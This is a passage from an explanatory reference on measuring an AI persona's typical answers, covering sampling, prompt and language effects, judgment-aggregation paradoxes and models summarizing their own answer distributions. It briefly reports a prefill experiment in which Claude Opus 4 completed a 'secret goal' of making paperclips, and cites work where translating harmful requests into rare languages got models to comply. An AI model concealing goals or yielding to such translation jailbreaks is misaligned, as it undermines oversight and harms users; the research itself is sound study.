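Answers from Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek v3.2 differ from the most common answer about equally often. Llama usually repeats the same unusual answer, while DeepSeek's answers vary. A single canonical answer would therefore describe Llama's behaviour well, but would often fail to match DeepSeek's next reply.

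An answer that differs from the usual one may still be a common second choice rather than a quirk of one model. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight replies, while most other models say "cheddar" and "apple". But GPT-5.6 Terra also named mango every time, and across all the models, mango made up 77 per cent of the fruit answers other than apple. Parikh found the same pattern in other categories, such as condiments, where mustard made up 91 per cent of the answers other than ketchup. When he asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were "durian".

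Eight identical replies are also weaker evidence of stability than they may seem. A model that gives an answer only 69 per cent of the time would still give it eight times in a row in about one test out of twenty.

An answer can stand for a persona only if the model gives it consistently. It does not have to differ from other models' answers, since two personas can share a favourite season just as two people can. Such differences matter only to a company that wants a distinctive character, or to a researcher who wants to know where an answer came from.

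### Character or common completion

Marks and colleagues propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each example in that later training acts as evidence about the Assistant's character, making the model more likely to simulate characters who would reply that way. In the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, the result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, so the theory does not require a single consistent character.

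This account suggests one way a frequent answer could mislead. Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal, a standard one in stories about AI takeovers. The opening words already implied that the character had a secret goal, so the model only had to supply a plausible one.

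The season question similarly presupposes a favourite, and "Autumn, for the colours" is a stock answer that many people might give. A larger sample would show more precisely how often the model gives this answer, but not whether the character has that preference. Refusals can be stock answers too. Marks and colleagues discuss the option of training assistants to give a fixed reply to questions about their emotions, and "I don't have a favourite season" could come from similar training.

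However, their account also makes it harder to separate a character's tastes from common completions. If the model builds the Assistant out of characters in its training text, any tastes the Assistant has will come from there too, including common ones. A better test is whether the answer depends on who is speaking. A tester can compare autumn's share with its share when the same model plays other characters:

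ratio = P(autumn | this persona) / P(autumn | other personas)

If this persona answers "autumn" 48 per cent of the time and the others do so 46 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1.04, and the persona makes almost no difference to the answer. If the others answer "autumn" only 8 per cent of the time, the ratio is 6, and the answer depends strongly on the persona. A low ratio does not prove that the persona lacks the preference, since other personas can share it. Like PMI, the ratio can also rank a rare but distinctive answer above the most frequent one. A report should therefore give the ratio alongside the persona's own share for each answer.

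Parikh also examined open models from before they learned to be assistants, using copies that their developers had released from several stages of training. For each category, he took about six answers that were common among the 105 models and checked which one the base model assigned the highest probability. This answer was also the overall favourite in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, depending on the base model, compared with 17 per cent by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68 per cent both before and after training on example conversations. Many of these preferences therefore seem to predate the Assistant persona.

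Some answers come from later training. The OLMo base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 replies to "Pick a word." After training on example conversations, the model chose it in 27 of 198 replies, more often than any other word. Two later stages of training reduced its share to 7 and then 2 per cent. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but their most frequent answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because v3.2's answers vary so much from one reply to the next.

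Word frequency alone does not explain which answers are most common. The leading answer was the word used most often in ordinary text, among those the models gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, carrot made up 92 per cent of the vegetable answers and potato less than 1 per cent, although "potato" is the more common word.

The theory also assumes that the Assistant has a special place among the characters a model can play. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides some evidence for this in Llama 3.1 70B. G. had the model write one-sentence summaries of news articles as 22 characters, including a librarian and a pirate. The model then judged, as each character and as the ordinary Assistant, whether it had written each summary. For the more distinctive characters, the best predictor of these judgements was how much easier the text was to predict for that character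 than for the Assistant. When he replaced the Assistant with other characters, few worked as well. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the best three of 23 candidates.

This suggests that the model uses the Assistant as a point of reference, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model. The model also seems to separate the Assistant only loosely from some other personas. As the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries, about the same as for its own, but only 0.05 to having written the pirate's. These results don't show that the Assistant has a favourite season, but they make it reasonable to ask about the default character.

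### Changing the length of the reply

Limiting replies to one word nearly eliminates paraphrase, though synonyms such as "autumn" and "fall" remain. Parikh could match answers by computer after removing punctuation and merging plurals and variants such as "t-rex" and "tyrannosaurus".

To check whether the limit also changed the answers, he repeated the prompts without it and recorded the first answer that each reply settled on. Oak's share was 94 per cent with the limit and 95 per cent without it, and blue's was 81 and 77 per cent. For painters, 59 per cent of the one-word replies named Picasso, but the longer replies most often named Vincent van Gogh. Parikh suggests that the limit favours people with a famous one-word name. The ranking of models by how unusual their answers were also changed, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two versions (1 would mean identical rankings). The limit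 preserved most of the strongest shared answers, but the one-word replies were less reliable for comparing individual models.

For a question of taste, a one-word limit also discourages refusals. If the persona in the season example stopped declining and its other answers kept their relative frequencies, autumn's share would rise from 0.48 to 0.67. Autumn would still be the modal meaning, but the result would no longer show that the persona often declines when it can answer freely.

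Longer answers about values may be less stable. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared short and long replies from five families of small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the short replies, the models chose between two actions in an everyday moral dilemma, such as whether a woman should make her health status public. Each action had a list of values it supported, such as honesty or privacy. The researchers used each model's choices in 1,360 dilemmas to estimate how strongly it favoured each value.

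For the long replies, they asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most preferred values first. Another language model identified the values in each argument. A value that first appeared in the second of ten arguments received a position of 0.2, and a lower average position meant a stronger preference.

Preferences estimated from short replies correlated only weakly with those estimated from long ones. Training the models to follow instructions or human preferences modestly improved the match. Replies with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with replies that had 5.

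Part of the difference may come from the measurements, because choosing an action differs from ordering arguments. A model might also list arguments in a conventional order despite the instructions. The models are much smaller than current commercial ones. Still, a company that samples one-sentence replies should not assume the same values will come first when its persona writes an essay.

### Changing the prompt

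The census clearly shows that the wording of a question can affect how large a share the leading answer gets. When Parikh asked for a gemstone, diamond had 30 per cent, sapphire 27, ruby 21 and emerald 14. When he asked a smaller group of 44 models for "a precious stone", diamond had 88 per cent. The different group may explain some of the change, but probably not most of it. A vote therefore has a clear winner with the second wording but only a narrow and uncertain one with the first.

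The options in the prompt can change the result more fundamentally. Mahajan and colleagues made each model choose between two values, then repeated the test but also let it answer that the values were equally important or that it depended on the situation. Models gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2 to 100 per cent of the comparisons. Many apparent preferences in the first test may therefore have come from forcing the models to choose.

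They also measured how well the values a model claimed to hold predicted its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When they allowed no neutral answers to either the questions about values or the dilemmas, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. When they allowed neutral answers only to the questions about values, it rose to about 0.7, because neutral answers dropped out of the ranking and left the stronger preferences. When they allowed neutral answers to the dilemmas as well, correlations for many models fell to around zero or below, since few clear choices remained. The same model can appear consistent or inconsistent depending on where neutral answers are allowed.

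A ranking that leaves out neutral answers describes only the comparisons in which the model took a side. If 90 of 100 replies are "It depends" and the other ten favour privacy, the most common meaning is "It depends". Reporting privacy as the persona's canonical value would describe only ten of the replies.

A model's reasoning setting can also affect how conventional its answers are. Parikh tested 25 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and 22 gave more conventional answers with their usual settings than with reasoning switched off. The average surprise was 1.54 bits with the usual settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning.

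Earlier messages are also part of the prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues report that models usually act as a helpful Assistant but can drift into uncharacteristic behaviour. They measure this drift using a direction in the model's internal states that indicates how closely the model is keeping to its default character. Answers sampled only from new conversations miss this drift, so they may not represent what the persona would say after a long or emotional exchange.

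### Changing the language

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured the same kind of internal direction in 31 languages, using Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each language, they averaged the model's internal states when it answered normally and, separately, when it played other roles. Subtracting the role-playing average from the normal one gives the direction towards the Assistant.

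The cosine similarity between each direction and the English one, which is 1 for identical directions, ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had 0.886, so measurement error is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The similarity was higher for languages with more text on the web, averaging 0.846 for the best represented group and 0.577 for the least. Chinese was an exception, at only 0.621 despite the large amount of Chinese text available. In languages with little text, the model's normal state was also closer to the states in which it played other roles.

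A model can reach the same answer from different internal states, so the internal differences do not show that the persona would name a different season in Swahili. Yoo and colleagues also relied on machine translations that no person had checked. But they cite earlier work in which translating harmful requests into less common languages made models more likely to comply, so some differences in behaviour between languages are well established. To find out whether a persona's tastes also differ, a tester has to sample replies in each language that matters. The tester can compare these replies by meaning, since "Autumn." and the Spanish "El otoño." can belong to the same class.

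### What "canonical" can mean

If the developer has not specified a particular taste for a persona, a canonical answer can only be one that is typical under stated conditions. Suppose a tester draws 100 replies from the season persona under each of five conditions and gets the results below, which are invented.

| Condition | Autumn | Declines | Spring | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question in English | 47 | 28 | 21 | 4 |
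| The same question reworded | 51 | 22 | 23 | 4 |
| One word only | 66 | 3 | 26 | 5 |
| A full paragraph | 38 | 41 | 17 | 4 |
| Original question in Spanish | 44 | 25 | 27 | 4 |

Autumn leads in four of the five conditions. In the paragraph condition, declining leads by three replies, too few to rule out chance. The tester can report that this version of the persona most often names autumn when it answers briefly in English or Spanish, and that longer replies are divided between autumn and declining. Saying only that the persona's favourite season is autumn could mislead someone who applies the claim to long replies.

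The number of conditions to test depends on how the answer will be used. A company whose product gives one-sentence answers in English can sample only those. A researcher who wants to attribute a stable value to the model needs the answer to hold under more conditions, preferably including a behavioural test such as the coin flip.

A company can also settle the answer by writing "favourite season: autumn" into the persona's description and training the persona on it. Autumn is then canonical because the company chose it, and the earlier count was only a reason for the choice. New samples would test whether the persona follows its description. If it still declines to pick a season in 28 per cent of replies, the company can revise the training or change the description to say that the persona likes autumn but doesn't always want to choose.

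## When one answer misrepresents the persona

A company that writes "favourite season: autumn" into a persona's description makes a claim about every conversation in which a user asks about seasons. The claim can mislead users even if autumn is the most probable meaning and the tester sampled and grouped the answers correctly.

### Leaders without a majority

In the season example, "autumn" makes up 48 per cent of replies, so it is the best single guess at the next reply, but that guess will be wrong 52 per cent of the time. If a user asks in three separate conversations, the chance of getting "autumn" all three times is only about 11 per cent (0.48³).

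Twenty per cent of the replies name spring instead of autumn, and another 28 per cent decline to choose, mostly by denying that the persona has a favourite season. Someone who had read only the description would not expect either kind of reply. When a question allows many answers, the most common one can have a much smaller share, as it did for virtues in Parikh's census.

### Leaders that depend on the equivalence rule

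In the music example, either jazz or classical music leads, depending on how the tester groups the answers. Reporting only one result hides this choice, but the tester can report both because they are compatible.

Sometimes the two results contradict each other. In the earlier variant of the season example, declining was the most probable single answer, but most replies still named a season. A description that combined the two results would say that the persona has no favourite season and also that it has one. Changing the equivalence rule amounts to asking a second question, and the contradiction comes from choosing a winner for each question separately.

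### Winners that do not fit together

Suppose that in each conversation a tester asks a persona whether it likes poetry, whether it likes mathematics, and whether it likes both. Suppose also that the results fall into three equal groups.

| Share of conversations | Likes poetry? | Likes mathematics? | Likes both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
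| Most common answer | Yes (2/3) | Yes (2/3) | No (2/3) |

Every conversation is consistent, but the most common answers to the separate questions describe a character that likes poetry and likes mathematics but does not like both, which is impossible. A larger sample would not help, because the contradiction remains even if the share of each answer is exactly right.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with an example from legal scholarship, in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only the contract and one accepts only the breach. A majority therefore accepts each point, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

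Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always turn consistent individual judgments into a collective set that is complete, consistent and includes everything that follows from it, if the procedure also meets three conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It gives every person the same weight.
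- It treats every proposition alike, so that the collective verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition.

When sampled conversations take the place of people, the first two conditions are hard to give up, because a tester can't choose which answers the model will give and has no reason to count one independent draw more than another. Choosing the most common answer to each question separately is one way to meet the last condition. The tester must therefore either let the answer to one question affect the answer to another, or leave some questions open.

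The comparison with a court is imperfect because judges, unlike sampled conversations, are entitled to have their votes count. Overruling a majority of judges therefore needs a justification, while contradicting most of the conversations only makes the description less accurate on that question.

Without the question about "both", the answers in the poetry example would no longer contradict each other, but a persona that likes poetry and likes mathematics would still match only a third of the conversations. In other cases the mismatch is harder to notice. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee accepts two of these points and rejects the third, and no two employees reject the same point. Every point therefore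 has a two-to-one majority, yet all three employees reject the sacrifice.

A persona could like exactly two of poetry, mathematics and music in every conversation, with each pair equally common. It would like each subject in two thirds of conversations, so combining its most common answer to each question would describe a persona that likes all three. That description is consistent, so a tester would have to compare it with whole conversations to find that it matches none of them. Long descriptions rarely match a whole conversation even when the answers are unrelated. If a persona gives its usual answer to each of ten unrelated questions 70 per cent of the time, it gives all ten usual answers in about 3 per cent of conversations (0.7¹⁰).

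### Checking for a clash

A tester has to ask related questions in the same conversation to find out which answers occur together. Suppose a model is asked whether it likes poetry in one set of conversations and whether it likes mathematics in another, and it says yes in two thirds of each set. The share of conversations in which it would say yes to both could be anywhere from one third to two thirds. At one third, most conversations would not combine the two tastes.

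The winning answers to k questions cannot clash if each appears in more than (k − 1)/k of the conversations. Each is then missing from fewer than 1/k of the conversations, so those missing at least one winning answer make up less than the whole, and at least one conversation contains them all. For three questions, the threshold is two thirds. Each winning answer in the poetry example has a share of exactly two thirds, which is not quite enough to guarantee this. For twenty questions, every winning answer would need a share above 95 per cent.

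Smaller majorities are enough if the conversations differ along a single scale. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls this unidimensional alignment. Suppose a persona varies only in how adventurous it is, and the tester asks whether it would enjoy a roller coaster, a parachute jump and so on. The tester can line up the conversations from most cautious to most adventurous, so that the yes answers to each question are all at one end. With an odd number of conversations, the middle one contains the majority answer to every question, so the winning answers occur together. The poetry example has no such order, because the conversations in which the persona likes both would have to be in the middle for the first two questions and at one end for the third.

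### Choosing the most probable profile

A profile is a complete set of answers to several questions. The tester can treat each profile as a meaning class and choose the most common one. The chosen profile is consistent as long as each conversation is. The poetry example gives a three-way tie, so suppose instead that the shares are 0.36 for liking only poetry, 0.34 for liking only mathematics and 0.30 for liking both. The most probable profile is then liking only poetry.

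In this profile the answer for mathematics is no, although it is yes in 64 per cent of conversations. In other cases, the most common profile can differ from the majority answer on every question. The following invented shares show whether a persona likes poetry, mathematics and music.

| Profile | Share |
|---|---|
| Likes none | 0.22 |
| Likes poetry and mathematics only | 0.20 |
| Likes poetry and music only | 0.20 |
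| Likes mathematics and music only | 0.20 |
| Likes all three | 0.18 |

The persona likes each subject in 58 per cent of conversations, but in its most common profile it likes none of them. There is only one way to like nothing, while the probability of general enthusiasm is split among several combinations of likes, much as the probability of one meaning is split among its wordings. A persona that sometimes denies having any tastes could therefore be described as having none, even if it usually expresses many.

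Each whole profile also becomes rare very quickly as questions are added. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow 1,048,576 combinations of answers, so all of the profiles in a sample of 100 conversations might be different, and none would be the most common. The tester can reduce this problem by counting combinations only within small groups of closely related questions, but answers from different groups may still contradict each other.

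A profile with more than half of the total probability avoids these drawbacks. Each of its answers must also have more than half of the probability, so the profile contains the majority answer to every question and the two methods give the same result.

### Answering in sequence

Another remedy is to settle the questions one at a time and let earlier answers limit later ones. List and Pettit describe a version in which a group votes on certain propositions first and accepts whatever follows from the results. In the original poetry example, the order of the questions decides which of the three characters becomes the canonical one. If the tester settles poetry and mathematics first, the majority answer to each is yes, so the answer to "both" must also be yes, even though it was no in two thirds of the conversations. If poetry and "both" come first, the answers are yes and no, so the persona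 cannot like mathematics. If mathematics and "both" come first, it cannot like poetry.

A more careful version uses conditional probabilities. After choosing yes for poetry, the tester considers only the conversations with that answer. With the shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the answer on poetry is yes in 66 per cent of conversations, and only 45 per cent of those also have a yes for mathematics (0.30/0.66). The tester therefore gets a persona that likes only poetry. If the tester starts with mathematics instead, the answer is yes in 64 per cent of conversations, and only 47 per cent of those also have a yes for poetry (0.30/0.64), so the tester gets a persona that likes only mathematics.

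This procedure is greedy decoding with questions in place of tokens, so it may not find the most probable profile. Its advantage is that every profile it reaches occurs in at least one conversation. But someone has to justify the order of the questions, for example by putting the ones that matter most to users first. List and Pettit warn that people often disagree about which propositions should come first.

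The sample also shrinks at each step. If every answer eliminates half of the remaining conversations, a sample of 100 will usually run out after about seven questions. A tester can avoid this by putting the chosen answers into the prompt and drawing a new sample of replies for each question, but this works only if the model's later answers are consistent with the earlier ones.

### Characters that stay open

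The same persona may like poetry in one conversation and not in another. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on the game of twenty questions. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A human player is supposed to choose the object at the start. Shanahan and his colleagues argue that a dialogue agent, a language model set up to take turns in a conversation, doesn't do this. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of possible objects.

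When the human gives up in a game of twenty questions and asks for the object, the agent names one that fits its earlier answers. If the human then regenerates that reply, the agent will sometimes name a different object that also fits. This could not happen if the agent had settled on one object at the start.

Shanahan and colleagues think that the same is true of the agent's character. In their account, the agent keeps a distribution over characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows it as the conversation continues. The poetry example fits this account well, because three characters are possible before the first question and each answer rules some out. The most probable answers to the questions, taken separately, describe the distribution at the start, so they need not belong to one character.

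The account is a limited guide to current personas. It mainly concerns base models, and further training can give a trait nearly all of the probability, leaving little undecided. Shanahan and colleagues note that an agent can also commit to a choice by writing it down, for instance in a hidden monologue. A model that writes out its reasoning could do this if the software keeps that reasoning available for later turns.

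In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models hold on to an unstated choice. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, inserted a reply saying it had done so, and asked whether the number was 1. They asked about each of the other numbers in separate conversations, with 200 trials for each number. If a model had chosen a number before the question and answered honestly, its probabilities of saying yes to the ten numbers would add up to 1.

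For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less, so they almost always said no, whatever the number. A few models had totals close to 1, including one version of GPT-4o at 1.085. But its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the result for ten numbers was probably a coincidence. Most of that version's yes answers were to the number seven.

The test gives good evidence that these models, from 2024 and 2025, did not choose a number in advance. It gives weaker evidence about tastes that training has already fixed, because a persona that names autumn in 99 per cent of conversations can be consistent without a hidden choice. Also, because the test supplied the reply, reasoning models seem to have had no earlier turn in which to write a number down.

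Another experiment by Huang and colleagues tested whether a model stays consistent when it answers questions in sequence. The model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt. A trial failed when none of the 60 objects on the researchers' list fitted all the answers. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions on average and completed 13.5 per cent of trials. The smaller GPT-4o-mini lasted about 41 and completed none.

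The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object, but their own follow-up suggests that this is only part of the cause. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of size, weight and other properties, it still completed only 27.5 per cent of trials. Many contradictions must therefore have come from mistakes in the comparisons. Questions about a persona's tastes are usually simpler, and newer models may do better, but a tester who builds a long profile in sequence should still check it for contradictions when it is finished.

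### Asserting only what the samples share

A description can include only what nearly all the conversations have in common, instead of choosing one character. List and Pettit discuss this strategy for groups, which could endorse only propositions with unanimous or very large support. In the poetry example, no single taste appears in every conversation, but "likes poetry, mathematics or both" is true of the character in all of them.

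A high threshold leaves many questions unanswered. List and Pettit observe that a group would usually get nothing done if it could act only on near-unanimous judgments. A persona's description would be similarly limited. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the replies in the season example don't support any claim about which season is the persona's favourite, or even the claim that it usually has one. They do support the claim that the persona names autumn, names spring or declines, which covers 96 per cent of replies. A tester can always reach the threshold by adding more alternatives, but the reader learns very little from a long list.

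Even if each claim holds in nearly all conversations, the whole description may also hold in only a few. If ten claims each hold in 91 per cent of conversations, and no two fail in the same conversation, all ten hold together in only 10 per cent. Requiring each claim to hold in every conversation prevents this, but a single odd reply can then remove a claim. The tester can check how many conversations fit all the claims together and drop the claims that lower that number most.

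### Reporting the distribution

The other response is to give the alternatives with their shares, as in "In 100 conversations, the persona named autumn 47 times, declined 28 times and named spring 21 times." This keeps information that a single answer omits. For linked questions, the report should give the share of each whole profile, because separate percentages for poetry and mathematics do not show how the two tastes combine.

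Such a report describes the persona from outside. If the persona itself told a user that it was 48 per cent in favour of autumn, the user might think it had mixed feelings, when the figure describes how its answers differ between conversations. The persona also seldom or never gives that reply when asked normally.

Instead of sampling answers, a tester might ask the model to describe its own range of answers. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can do this. They first developed a metric for how well one piece of text represents a whole distribution of answers.

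1. Draw 50 answers to a question from the model under test, and obtain the summary to be evaluated.
2. Draw another answer from the same model and hide one of its words.
3. Have a second model, the judge, predict the hidden word after reading the summary, and again after reading the 50 answers instead.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities. The researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
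5. Repeat this for the other words, apart from very common ones, and for 50 further answers, then average the distances over 1,000 questions from each dataset.

If the summary contains the same information as the 50 answers, the judge should make the same predictions from either, and the distance should be small. For example, if a model usually names Edmund Barton as Australia's first prime minister but sometimes names someone else, a summary that mentions only Barton would lead the judge to expect "Barton" too often.

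In tests, the metric gave good summaries a better score than summaries with altered facts in 98.8 per cent of pairs, and than accurate but incomplete ones in 93.2 per cent. It also agreed with the majority preference of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another (0.69 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 20 models on three sets of factual questions. The table gives scores for some of them, multiplied by 1,000. Lower scores are better.

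| Model | Greedy reply | Asked for a summary | Asked to reason, then summarize | Shown 20 of its own answers, then asked to summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking a model to describe all its possible answers rarely scored better than the greedy reply, which mentions only one, and never by more than 2 points. Models trained to reason at length did no better. When the researchers sampled 20 answers from a model and gave them back to it to summarize, the summary scored higher than the greedy reply for 19 of the 20 models.

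Part of the reason is that the greedy reply is hard to improve on when a model always gives the same answer, as Gemma 3 27B did on 71 per cent of questions. A summary that lists other possibilities is then wrong. Qwen2.5 72B often made this mistake after reasoning. Its summaries offered several answers for about two thirds of the questions on which its sampled answers all agreed, compared with 85 per cent of those on which they differed, so the summaries only weakly reflected the model's uncertainty.

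Training did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 summaries made from samples. Its scores improved on the questions used in training but not on new ones, which suggests it had memorized particular summaries.

These results come from factual questions, so they do not directly show how well a model would describe its persona's tastes. The scores also have no natural scale, so it is hard to say how much a reader would notice a difference of 7 points. The metric does not penalize length, so pasting in all 50 answers would probably score very well. Even so, a tester who can sample has no good reason to rely on a persona's own estimate of how often it says "autumn". Summarizing 20 samples took 4.5 seconds on average in these tests, compared with 1.6 seconds for a greedy reply.

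### A rule for one answer, a split answer or none

The following rule is this reference's own proposal. Its thresholds are conventions that a tester can change to suit the purpose, but only before drawing the sample. The tester should also decide in advance which equivalence rules are reasonable and under what conditions people will use the answer. For linked questions, the rule applies to whole profiles.

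1. **Give one answer** if the same meaning has more than half of the replies under every chosen equivalence rule and condition, and the 95 per cent interval for its share lies entirely above one half. With 100 replies, this takes at least 60.
2. **Give a split answer** if no meaning passes that test but two or three meanings together account for at least 90 per cent of replies. State their shares, the equivalence rule and any condition that changes the order.
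3. **Give no answer** in all other cases. State only what at least 95 per cent of conversations have in common, if that is informative.

The season persona named autumn in 47 replies, refused in 28 and named spring in 21. It gets a split answer, which says that it most often names autumn but sometimes names spring or says it has no favourite. The poetry persona also gets a split answer, because its three profiles are equally common and cover every conversation. A persona that names hundreds of different favourite books gets no answer, even if one title comes up slightly more often than the rest.
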